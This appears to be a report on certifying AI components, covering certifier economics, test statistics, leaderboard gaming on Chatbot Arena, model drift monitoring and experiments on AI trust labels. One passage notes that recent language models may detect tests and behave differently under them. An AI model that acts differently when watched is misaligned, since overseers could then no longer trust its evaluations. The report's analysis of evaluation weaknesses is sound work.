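A maker who fails with one certifier can try another. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) analysed a market with strict certifiers, which pass only high-quality products, and lenient ones, which also pass low-quality products and reject only those nobody would want. In the model, makers do not know the quality of their products in advance, and certifiers make no mistakes, keep to their announced rules and do not publish rejections. The main example is academic journals, since authors usually submit to the top ones first and work down.

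Suppose a sellable product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40 to buyers, and a second application delays the sale enough to cost a tenth of the price. If all makers go straight to a lenient certifier, buyers value its mark at 70. A maker who first tries a strict certifier that passes only the better products then gets 100 or 63 with equal chance, an average of 81.5, so every maker tries it. But buyers infer that every product with the lenient mark has failed the strict certifier, and they value it at 40. Makers now average 68, less than the 70 they would get if they all went straight to the lenient certifier.

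Forcing certifiers to publish rejections solves the makers' problem. Trying the strict certifier first would still be worth 68, but going straight to the lenient one would be worth 70, so makers do that. Buyers can then no longer tell products worth 100 from those worth 40, because both carry the same mark. Farhi and colleagues prove that this kind of transparency never hurts makers as a group but can help or hurt buyers. In their model, when makers can choose how much effort to put into quality, publishing rejections never raises quality and sometimes lowers it.

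A certifier that gave a full grade at once would avoid the delay. In the example, makers would average 70 minus the extra cost of finer grading, so they would prefer this to the two-step route if that cost were below 2. Farhi and colleagues conclude that graded certificates are more likely when fine grading is cheap and makers are impatient and not too afraid of exposure. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite a 2010 survey in which environmental labels took an average of 4.3 months to award. An automated test of a name-recognition model can run far faster and more cheaply, which favours grades with several levels.

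### Certifiers paid by those they certify

In all the models described so far, certifiers may withhold information but do not lie. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops this assumption to study the agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. In the model, an agency learns, with some error, whether an investment is good or bad. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand this conflict of interest, and others take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors can find out whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its later ratings.

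The agency inflates a rating whenever the fee exceeds the future profit it expects to lose through damage to its reputation. If $10 million of future profit is at stake and the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, the expected loss is $200,000, so the agency inflates the rating for any larger fee. Trusting investors raise the fee that an agency can charge for a good rating. Inflation is therefore most likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail and expose inflated ratings.

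Competition can make matters worse, because an issuer that can choose between two agencies has more chances to buy only a flattering rating. Bolton and colleagues found that one honest agency serves the market better than two honest ones, but that two honest agencies serve it better than one that lies. This conflicts with Lizzeri's more favorable result on competition, but Lizzeri's certifiers do not lie. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, found that restricting competition between rating agencies helps under some conditions and hurts under others.

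Ratings shopping can mislead buyers even if no certifier lies. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), as Farhi and colleagues describe it, assumes that every agency gives an unbiased forecast, that sellers choose which ratings to publish, and that buyers are naive. Suppose a recogniser has a true quality of 70, and two certifiers are each equally likely, independently, to score it 10 points too high or too low. A maker who commissions both and publishes the better score will show 80 three times out of four, for an average of 75. If the certifiers' errors are 20 points, the average rises to 80. Makers gain more from shopping when tests are less precise, which suggests that the problem could be serious for products as hard to test as general-purpose language models.

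Better-informed buyers would not remove the problem entirely. In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (2015), Sangiorgi and Spatt assumed rational buyers who cannot tell how many ratings a seller obtained. These buyers adjust what they pay to allow for the bias, but the published ratings are still noisier guides to value, and some money goes to the wrong projects. When buyers know a rating exists, the seller has to disclose it. A public register of every test a developer commissioned would therefore help somewhat, even if it omitted the results.

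Bolton and colleagues recommend going further, with fees paid before the agency proposes a rating and compulsory publication of every rating produced. Paying in advance removes the reward for flattery, but it also weakens the agency's reason to work hard, so they would have a regulator oversee its methods. (A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tried a related change in how auditors were chosen and paid.)

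Charging buyers instead also has a drawback. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers pay, a missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide, but when buyers pay, they can infer nothing from its absence, and the certifier gains from keeping the market opaque. This argument for charging sellers holds only if the certificates are honest.

Rating agencies' executives have long argued that their reputation keeps them honest, since nobody would pay for ratings that investors had stopped believing. The theory supports this argument under fairly strict conditions. Failures must become known, buyers must be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake, and they must then stop trusting the certifier. Future business must also be worth much more than today's fee. In a two-period version of Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency with a 2 per cent chance of exposure tells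 the truth only if it values future profits at 50 times what it could gain now by lying. A certifier that depends on a few large clients is under even more pressure to lie. Reputation may also keep an agency honest only for a time. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, whose model Bolton and colleagues summarise, found that an agency may build trust through accurate ratings and later exploit it by selling inflated ones.

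### Assumptions that fail for AI components

Most of these models treat quality as a single number that all buyers rank in the same way. A recogniser that scores 90 on ordinary conversation and 50 on drug names has the same average as one with those scores reversed. Both would fall into the fourth of the five bands, although a hospital and a call centre would want different ones. A maker seeking a higher band would also improve whichever score is cheaper to raise, possibly lowering the other. Cihon and colleagues call this kind of displacement the "waterbed effect". Separate grades for each property would help, but they would require more tests, more thresholds to justify and a longer label.

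The theory also treats a product as fixed once the certifier has measured it, but the maker of an online model may change it every week. In the voluntary certification example, nobody applies under any scheme if certification costs more than 50. If that is the limit for a year, a test costing 1 unit is too expensive for a maker who must repeat it for 52 weekly versions. The certifier could let small updates through untested, but then a maker could earn the grade with one version and replace it with a cheaper one.

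Rare harms are the hardest problem because they weaken the penalty meant to keep certifiers honest. A recogniser that confuses two drug names might injure one patient in many thousands, years after certification, and investigators might never learn whether the recogniser, the rest of the scribe or the doctor was at fault. The certifier's chance of exposure could then be far below 2 per cent. Bolton and colleagues also assume that investors can discover after a default what the agency had known, though they admit that this is difficult in practice. It could be easier for software. An independent body that kept every submitted system, as the Dyff prototype does, along with the tests and the original results, could check after an accident whether the certifier had reported what it found.

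## Technical evidence on whether tests can support a grade

An honest certifier with no conflict of interest can still award the wrong grade. The test may be too small to separate a B from a C, or too different from the conditions in which people use the product. Developers may also have learned what the test contains. Even a sound result for a component may reveal little about the product that contains it or about later versions. Larger samples are a fairly inexpensive way to solve the first problem, but they don't help with most of the others.

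### How many test items a grade needs

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 4 per cent of drug names wrong, and a certifier gives a B to any recogniser that gets no more than 5 per cent wrong. On a test of 400 names, this one will make 16 errors on average, but by chance it will sometimes make 21 or more and miss the B. If errors are independent, the probability of this is 12.7 per cent. With 4,000 names, the probability of missing the B falls below 0.1 per cent.

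| True error rate | Deserved grade | Chance of the wrong grade, 400 items | Chance of the wrong grade, 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | B | 13% | 0.08% |
| 4.8% | B | 37% | 26% |
| 6% | C | 23% | 0.4% |

Testing on ten times as many items nearly eliminates clear grading mistakes but leaves many of those near a grade boundary. These matter less to buyers, since recognisers with error rates of 4.8 and 5.2 per cent are almost equally good, but they matter a good deal to a maker who loses a contract because of a lower letter grade. Printing the measured error rate and its margin of error beside the grade would let buyers see how close the result was to the boundary.

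A certifier that worries more about undeserved grades can demand a safety margin. To be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 5 per cent, it could allow at most 12 errors in 400 names. The recogniser with a true error rate of 4 per cent would then get a B less than one time in five. With 4,000 names at the same confidence level, the recogniser would get a B more than nine times in ten.

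These figures are optimistic because errors are rarely independent. If the 400 names come from 20 recorded consultations, one doctor's accent or one noisy room can cause errors in 20 names at once. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same consultation, the usual correction divides the sample size by 2.9, so the 400 names carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. Ontario's test of AI scribes used two consultations, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

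Reporting results separately for each group also requires more test data. NameFinder, the fictional model on the specimen label, had to find at least 90 per cent of the names in each of five groups. A model that truly finds 92 per cent of the names in every group would pass all five only 38 per cent of the time if the certifier tested it on 100 names per group. With 1,000 names per group, it would pass about 95 per cent of the time.

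Research benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compare models, seldom account for statistical uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission is a matter of habit, and an evaluation authority could correct it with little effort.

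Rare failures are much harder to rule out by testing. If a component fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 400 trials with no failure, a certifier can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 0.75 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the certifier would need about three million trials without a failure, and aviation's targets for its worst failures are stricter than that.

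Even a component twice as safe as required would usually fail such a test. If it fails on average once in two million uses, it has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in three million trials, and the certifier would then need to run more. Software can run three million trials, but someone has to supply realistic inputs and correct answers for them.

Certifiers can focus their tests on inputs likely to cause trouble, such as drug names that sound alike. This is a good way to find hazards to warn users about, but it does not give the overall failure rate unless the certifier also knows how often those inputs occur in practice.

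The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that machine-learning components do not meet the standards for safety-critical use, because the statistics behind them give too little weight to rare events. Training usually minimises the average error, which can mean more mistakes in unusual situations in return for fewer in common ones. Mathematical proof could not replace testing either. The report found that methods for proving properties of neural networks were orders of magnitude behind the vision models then in use.

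### Repeated attempts and leaked tests

The recogniser with a true error rate of 6 per cent deserves a C, but it has a 23 per cent chance of getting a B from a single test of 400 names. If its maker submits ten equally good variants with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a B is 93 per cent. The best of the ten will show an error rate of about 4.2 per cent on average, although the true rate of each is 6 per cent. Submitting several variants also raises the chance of a B when they make mostly the same mistakes, but by less.

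Chatbot Arena is a popular website that ranks language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers could publish the score of the version they preferred and keep the rest private. The paper acknowledges that many of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

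How much a developer gains from this is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

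A small experiment suggests that the operators are closer to right about how much luck alone can raise a score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95 per cent margins, the best score among ten identical copies would exceed the model's true score by about 15 points on average. LMArena rightly points out that the two margins overlap, so the scores are consistent, but four other models ranked between the two copies. A 15-point gain is small on the Arena's scale but large enough to change a model's rank, or its grade if the model is near a boundary.

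The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on new items. Luck does not carry over, so the 6 per cent recogniser would again have a 23 per cent chance of a B. Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, follow this principle. Developers may still test several variants before release, but Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release.

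Fresh votes do not help if the developer has learned what the test rewards. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result does not carry over to live voting, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI. That is a fair defence of the Arena, but the result is still relevant to certifiers, whose tests will often be fixed sets of questions too.

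Under its 2026 rules, Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve, which an evaluation authority would have to refuse to do. Published tests are a bigger problem because developers can train on them unintentionally. Bean and colleagues found that about four in ten of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the answers were in a model's training data.

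Scores leak information about the test data even when the data is kept secret. A developer who submits a hundred versions and keeps whichever changes raise the score is slowly fitting the model to the hidden data, as the team that cheated at ImageNet did on purpose. McGregor and Hostetler therefore want the authority to control the release of scores as well as data. A letter grade from A to D reveals much less per submission than a score to two decimal places. The authority can also limit the number of attempts and replace part of the test each year.

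Rotating the test items can change a recogniser's grade even when the recogniser itself hasn't changed. If next year's drug names are harder and every recogniser's error rate rises by one percentage point, one with a rate of 4.5 per cent will drop from B to C. Keeping some secret items in successive tests would let the authority measure the difference in difficulty and correct for it, but those shared items would then need the most protection.

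### Whether the test resembles real use

In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, the entry that led on Facebook's own footage fell from about 83 per cent accuracy there to about 57 per cent on users' videos. The eventual winner, with about 65 per cent on users' videos, had ranked only fourth on Facebook's footage, with about 82 per cent. Testing on more footage of the same kind would have made the scores more precise without showing how well the detectors worked on users' videos. According to McGregor and Hostetler, the competitors had mostly built detectors of swapped faces, which missed many other ways of altering a video.

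A grade based on Facebook's footage would have misled buyers about both entries. If an A required a score above 80 per cent, both would have received one, although neither reached 70 per cent in real use. The label would also have hidden an eight-point difference between them. Only the videos from users revealed the problem, and an authority can collect such data only after people have started using products of that kind.

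The National Academies describe several ways a component's surroundings can differ from its training data. Engineers may have simulated dangerous situations that they could not safely record. A medical imaging system may be trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at one that treats military veterans. A model may also have learned to rely on a misleading clue, as when one distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Such a model will pass a certifier's test if the test photographs also show bears in snow.

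Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing the backgrounds and seeing whether the answers change, but they can only vary what they think of. The National Academies found that a component's validity rests on assumptions that nobody can check before it goes into use, in particular that its data cover all the important ways future inputs may be new.

Most research benchmarks would be a weak basis for a grade in this respect. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, just over half came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Among those that defined the ability they tested, almost half used a contested definition, such as one for "harmlessness". The reviewers also point out that exams that forbid calculators use easy numbers, so a model's score on them does not predict how it will do with awkward ones.

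The review covers papers published up to 2024, mostly on measuring broad abilities such as reasoning. Testing whether a speech recogniser transcribes drug names correctly in Ontario clinics is easier, because there is little doubt about what counts as an error and recordings from clinics could supply the test. General-purpose language models are much harder to grade, and recent ones often detect that they may be under test, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

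A narrow scope is therefore the best available protection. McGregor and Hostetler would restrict a new product to the conditions that existing data cover and widen the scope as data from real use arrive. In their example, a company that planned to sell a device in 30 countries has data from only one, so it sells there and runs trials in the other 29. A certifier could likewise limit its first label to that country. But buyers elsewhere would get no grade, and some would probably assume that the published one applies to them.

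The National Academies also suggest a check on the certifier, in which separate teams draw up the requirements independently and then compare them. Close agreement is a sign that the requirements are sound. Two authorities could check their tests the same way, with each collecting its own recordings. If they ranked the recognisers in a similar order, buyers would have more reason to trust the grades than if either authority had tested on a larger sample.

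### Better parts in worse products

A grade can be accurate for a component and still mislead someone building a product. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captions photographs. Its first component lists the objects and activities in the picture. The second writes 500 possible captions from that list alone, and the third chooses the best.

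Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to simulate better components, because building them would have taken months. The workers corrected one component's output by hand, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and other workers judged the captions for 1,000 photographs.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| List of activities | 57.1% |
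| List of objects | 69.1% |
| Implausible or clumsy captions | 59.3% |
| Final choice from the ten best captions | 73.6% |
| Everything | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities did not help. The fall of 0.7 points could easily be chance, but a near-perfect list should have produced a clear rise. The second component could not always use the better information. In one case, the workers removed a computer that the first component had wrongly listed in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The second component rated a bear with glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead, so the caption got worse. The system's designers had expected improving the first component to matter most, but improving the third mattered more.

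That experiment left the other components unchanged, though retraining might have let them adapt. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that retraining is not always enough. They used software of the kind found in self-driving cars, in which one model estimates distances from a pair of cameras and others use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, then retrained the detectors. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better.

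| Detector | With the old distance model | With the better distance model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, second design | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.02 | 43.10 |

For cars, a label with separate grades for short and long range could have prevented the mistake. The new model was more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were, so separate grades would have led the buyer to choose the old model.

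The pedestrian result is more troubling, because the test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model's estimates were better. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were probably noisier with the new model, and this seems to have worsened what it learned about near ones. When Wu and colleagues trained the first design on near pedestrians alone, it scored 34.20 with the new distance model and 30.53 with the old one. The better component now helped, but the product was still no better than the original combination, and no label on the distance model could have predicted these results.

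Wu and colleagues also describe products in which two components make opposite errors that cancel out, so fixing one exposes the other. They call this kind of dependence "entanglement". It is not the normal case, and they acknowledge that better components often improve the models that depend on them. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes that a product's quality rises whenever one of its parts improves. The experiments show that this assumption can fail, but not how often.

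A grade can help an engineer draw up a shortlist, but the choice between the last few candidates should depend on tests of the whole product. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), an account of running products that combine several models at a large company for a year, describes some that responded too slowly although every model in them met its own time limit. Testing the whole product need not be slow, as the paper also reports that swapping one model while keeping the others fixed greatly sped up improvement.

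Faults between components can be hard to notice. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a product that retrieves documents and writes answers from them. After a routine rebuild of its index, about 40 per cent of the documents it retrieved were irrelevant, and its quality score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for eleven days because every component passed its own checks. Of the 150 incidents they collected, 51 per cent were silent in this way, and these took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The collection includes only products with two or more interacting components, and the business cases come from a few organisations, so it cannot show how common such faults are in general.

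Safety engineers start from the product. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, hold that a component's safety is meaningful only within a particular system and setting. For example, if a car must locate pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing, engineers might require that the box its vision model draws around a person be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. They test the model against that requirement, then test again after installing it.

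When a component is sold to hundreds of unknown buyers, the certifier has no single system to start from, but can choose a typical one and describe it in the conditions of use, much as UL does for switches. For a cancer-screening model, Hawkins and colleagues would want to specify the permitted types of X-ray machine and whether a doctor independently checks the results. The buyer's own test of the finished product remains the weak point. The National Academies found major gaps in methods for evaluating models on their own, and even larger gaps in methods for evaluating whole systems in the settings where people use them.

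### Changes after certification

Sometimes the released product differs from the tested version from the first day. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said that the Llama 4 model on their leaderboard had been customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added Meta's public version. Arena now removes a model if the released version differs from the one it tested, until it can retest.

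Anyone who holds a model's files can easily detect a change by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one of the model's numbers changes. In 2025, Esche, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*, using a network like those that speed cameras use to distinguish cars from trucks. The hash flagged every update but could not distinguish a slight improvement from a complete replacement. A certifier relying on it would therefore have to retest after every change or ignore some changes without knowing whether they mattered. Customers who can reach the model only over the internet cannot use this method because they don't have the files.

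Esche and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's national metrology institute, therefore built a monitor that needs no access to the files. A second network learns to predict the monitored network's answers and triggers an alarm if its predictions become clearly less accurate. When they swapped in a network trained to recognise horses and birds as well as cars and trucks, the monitor's accuracy fell below 40 per cent and the alarm went off. The alarm did not go off during a series of gradual updates, or when they swapped in a different, larger network doing the same task.

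This silence is partly intended, since harmless updates should not trigger alarms. But the monitor checks only whether the component behaves as before, and it keeps learning from the component's latest answers. If the component got worse slowly enough, the monitor would come to treat the worse behaviour as normal. The monitor could support a certificate by catching abrupt changes, but detecting slow decline would still require a fresh test with known answers.

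Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a purchased model further on its own data, raises a similar problem. It can greatly change how a model performs, as the Arena experiment showed, and it creates a version the certifier has not tested. Esche and colleagues point out that a component which keeps learning after installation will develop differently in every device. A certificate for the original model could cover these altered versions only if someone tested each of them, or at least a sample.

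A component can also become unreliable without changing. In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a scheduled job switched the model that indexes a product's documents but left the old model in place for search queries. The two no longer matched, and the product gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents for nine days until a user complained. The model that wrote the answers had not changed, so its certificate would have looked valid throughout. McGregor and Hostetler give the example of an image classifier for phones that gets worse as manufacturers release new cameras. They propose that the authority add pictures from each new phone to the test.

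Expiry dates and regular retesting deal with much of this, provided that the tests are large enough. Suppose the recogniser with a true error rate of 4 per cent never changes and is tested on 400 new names every year. Over five years it has a 49 per cent chance of losing its B at least once. With 4,000 names a year, the chance is below 0.5 per cent. Frequent small tests would therefore produce many upgrades and downgrades caused only by chance, and buyers would be right to ignore them.

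The remedies also conflict. If a developer releases a new version every week and the certifier tests each one with 4,000 fresh names to prevent leaks, the certifier would need 208,000 names a year for this one property. It could save effort by reusing a secret set for routine updates and reporting only whether the grade still holds, with fresh names for the annual test and major changes. Someone would then have to decide which changes are major, and the National Academies warn that small changes to data, settings or surroundings can have very large effects.

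## Experiments and surveys on how people read AI labels

Most experiments on AI labels test whether a label makes people trust a system more. It usually does, though the effect varies widely and seems to depend on who issued the label.

### Seals that a system has or lacks

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a sample of 302 that matched the Swiss census. The survey described uses of AI with low or high stakes for the user. A certification label significantly raised trust in the AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews showed that labels could ease worries about data, such as privacy, but that worries about how well the model performs were harder to address.

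A component grade is mainly supposed to report performance, and a label that states performance might earn more trust than a general seal of trustworthiness. *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), from the medical laboratory trade magazine MLO, describes a survey of 3,000 US adults by two Michigan universities. People were 32.5 per cent more likely to trust a medical AI if it performed at least as well as a medical professional. Regulatory approval also raised trust.

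In a preregistered online study, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024, *In seal we trust?*) found that trust seals generally did not change participants' trust in AI systems. Trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal, but people who trust institutions may also be more ready to trust AI, so the seal may not explain all of the increase. Participants most wanted verification, yet they understood verification seals the least, so a seal can meet a real demand and still leave readers unsure what the certifier did.

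Three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) produced the largest effects. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used "MyJob", a fictional AI system, to decide whom to interview. They then used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence, its goodwill and honesty, and their own intention to use such systems.

In the first experiment, 128 people saw the description with or without a simple seal for trustworthy AI and an explanation of it. The second, with 232 people, added a more detailed seal that listed the European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages. Most of these participants lived in Germany, and the average age was about 28. The third experiment used the detailed seal with 846 people, selected by a survey company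 to represent the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Half of them rated higher-stakes systems (MyJob and one for university admissions), and the other half rated systems that recommended music and television series.

| Experiment | Seal | Rise in perceived competence | Rise in perceived goodwill and honesty | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
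| Second | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Second | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Third | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

(The figures for the first two experiments allow for how well participants said they understood AI. Those for the third are differences between group averages.)

The effects all run in the same direction but vary in size. The same simple seal on the same imaginary system had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the researchers recruited both groups in the same way. The third experiment, which is the best guide because its sample was the largest and most representative, found the smallest effect on intention to use. At 0.43 standard deviations, that effect is still not trivial, since it would put the average person who saw the seal above about two-thirds of those who did not. But the average intention rose only from 3.40 to 4.04, just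 above the scale's neutral point of 4.

The third experiment also measured how a seal on one system affects ratings of another. Every participant rated two systems. In one group, one of the two had the seal, while in the other group neither did. The researchers told both groups when a system had not received a label. People who had seen a certified system rated the uncertified one 0.30 points lower for competence than the other group did, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower, although they knew nothing else against it. If certification is slow or expensive, good components still waiting for a test could therefore lose customers.

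### Why the results differ

The issuer probably explains part of the disagreement. In the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the seal after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from the Commission's expert group. Few participants would have had reason to doubt this. When readers can form their own view of the issuer, that view appears to matter a lot. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people, found that how fair applicants thought AI-based hiring was depended heavily on how much they trusted the certification label. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) found that consumers approve more of non-profit certifiers than of for-profit ones. A new evaluation authority would start without a reputation, so its first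 labels might have little effect on buyers, however good its tests were.

Wischnewski and colleagues suggested that a seal works best on a moderately trustworthy system and has less influence when people already strongly trust or distrust the system.

The studies also disagree about whether labels have a larger effect when the stakes are higher. Scharowski and colleagues found that they do, whereas de Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference, even though their participants recognised that hiring and admissions mattered more than music. The second result does not rule out a difference, because the seal's extra effect on intention to use at high stakes could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.22 and 0.56 points. The upper end is about as large as the seal's whole effect at low stakes.

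Wording is another possible cause. In de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, participants read that a system met the criteria for trustworthy AI and then answered questions about whether they trusted it, so some may have repeated what they had read. The researchers did not check how participants understood the seal, and they acknowledge that its novelty may also limit how far the results apply outside the experiment. Nobody applied for a real job, paid for anything or suffered from a mistake. Such experiments can show that people notice a seal and accept its message in principle, but not how they would behave after months of using the product or how many would see the seal on a crowded web page.

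### Labels with several levels

Two experiments by Christina Pfeuffer, a psychologist in Germany, varied the grade. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants described as having a low, intermediate or high level of data security and privacy. At higher levels, people trusted the products more, felt less anxious and said they would pay more for them.

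The format of the label also mattered. People trusted a product more when its label gave the same level in words rather than as a traffic light, but they would pay more for a higher level when the label was a traffic light.

The second experiment, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), used the traffic light to show overall trustworthiness. In Germany and Austria, 100 people each rated 16 imaginary products. Some products had a red, yellow or green label, some had none, and half came with an advertising slogan. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to green. The slogans made no difference to trust, even for products without a label.

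In both experiments, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products with the middle grade, even though people in the second already knew about the labels and saw labelled and unlabelled products in the same session. This could undermine a voluntary scheme. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, makers of poor products also don't apply for a label, but buyers allow for this and value unlabelled products accordingly. If real buyers keep assuming that unlabelled products are average, a maker who expects a red label gains by not applying.

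De Almeida and colleagues found that unlabelled systems lost trust, which seems to conflict with this. The difference may come from what participants compared. In the British experiment, the only labelled system had passed, so the unlabelled one looked worse by comparison. Pfeuffer's participants also saw products with red labels, and an unlabelled product could look good next to those. The British participants also read an explicit statement that the system had no certificate, but this cannot explain the loss of trust, because both groups read it.

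### Professional readers

The people who choose components are mostly engineers and managers. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who used AI at work or had an interest in it, including software developers, a maintenance manager, a start-up's chief executive and a student. Eight had trained basic models on their own data, and three were experts. The interviewers showed participants labels for two image classifiers. The labels were modelled on the European Union's energy label and combined an overall grade with colour-coded ratings for accuracy, energy use, speed and robustness, much like the care labels that Morik and colleagues designed.

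The interviewees liked how quickly they could take in the label, and one compared it to shopping for a washing machine. The labels took far less time to read than research papers, model cards and blog posts. The interviewees also made more than 50 remarks about how such labels could help with decisions. But several would still go to the paper for detail, and one AI developer said he would rather test the models himself.

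Even this fairly skilled group misread parts of the label. Robustness meant that a classifier still works when someone deliberately alters its input. One interviewee, who used AI tools but did not train models, thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinates, a term for chatbots making things up. Others did not recognise the model or ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind the accuracy figure. Someone who has never heard of ImageNet cannot judge whether a model that scores well on it is likely to work on X-rays or factory parts.

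Many interviewees were confused about the overall grade. Twenty remarks concerned how it combined the separate ratings, and one software developer asked how much weight accuracy had compared with power use. Such questions are reasonable, because accuracy counted for little in Ontario's scores for AI scribes. Another 14 remarks concerned the colours and their use to rank models against one another. A cloud engineer asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?", which a user cannot work out from a ranking. Interviewees suggested adding a second page to explain the measurements and letting users set the weights to suit their own priorities. Adjustable weights would make a grade more useful to an individual buyer, but two suppliers could then advertise different grades for the same component.

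The interviewees also disagreed about who should issue labels. Many wanted a central, official or independent body, but had trouble naming one. Nearly half worried about bias, for instance that a company might bribe the authority or trick the labelling system. One said this had happened with organic food. Some preferred to have developers label their own models, using tools that anyone could use to repeat the tests.

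Fischer and colleagues also concluded that the labels encouraged people to think about energy use. The evidence for this is weak, because the interviewers had asked people to rate the importance of each property on the label, including energy. Fischer had also helped to develop the labels. The sample leaned towards people who would like them, since the interviewees had volunteered for a study about the labels and five had worked with at least one of the researchers. Their misunderstandings are therefore stronger evidence than their praise, because a less interested group would probably have misunderstood the labels at least as often.

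### Raising trust and matching it to quality

A label can raise average trust without helping buyers choose, and can help them choose without raising average trust. Suppose one speech recogniser gets 2 per cent of drug names wrong and another gets 10 per cent wrong, but buyers cannot tell them apart and give both 4 out of 7 for trust. If a seal raises both scores to 5, buyers are no better at choosing between the two and are more likely to buy the bad one instead of nothing. A graded label that raises the good recogniser to 5 and lowers the bad one to 3 helps buyers choose, but average trust stays at 4. Researchers who measured only average trust would therefore count the seal as a success and the graded label as a failure.

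The important measures are how much more people trust good products than bad ones, and whether they choose the better one. De Almeida and colleagues could not measure these, because their hiring system was fictional and had no error rate. Pfeuffer varied the grade, but assigned the colours to the products at random and gave no thresholds for them. Participants responded to the colours anyway. Those who knew more about AI seemed to respond more strongly, with higher trust in green products and lower trust in red ones. Their knowledge did not stop them from relying on meaningless grades, though the experiment gave them no way to discover that the grades were meaningless.

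*Putting an artificial intelligence-generated label on it comes naturally* (2025) found that fictitious labels influenced consumers' choice of wine as much as accredited ones did. If buyers of AI components behave similarly, genuine labels will need legal protection against imitations.

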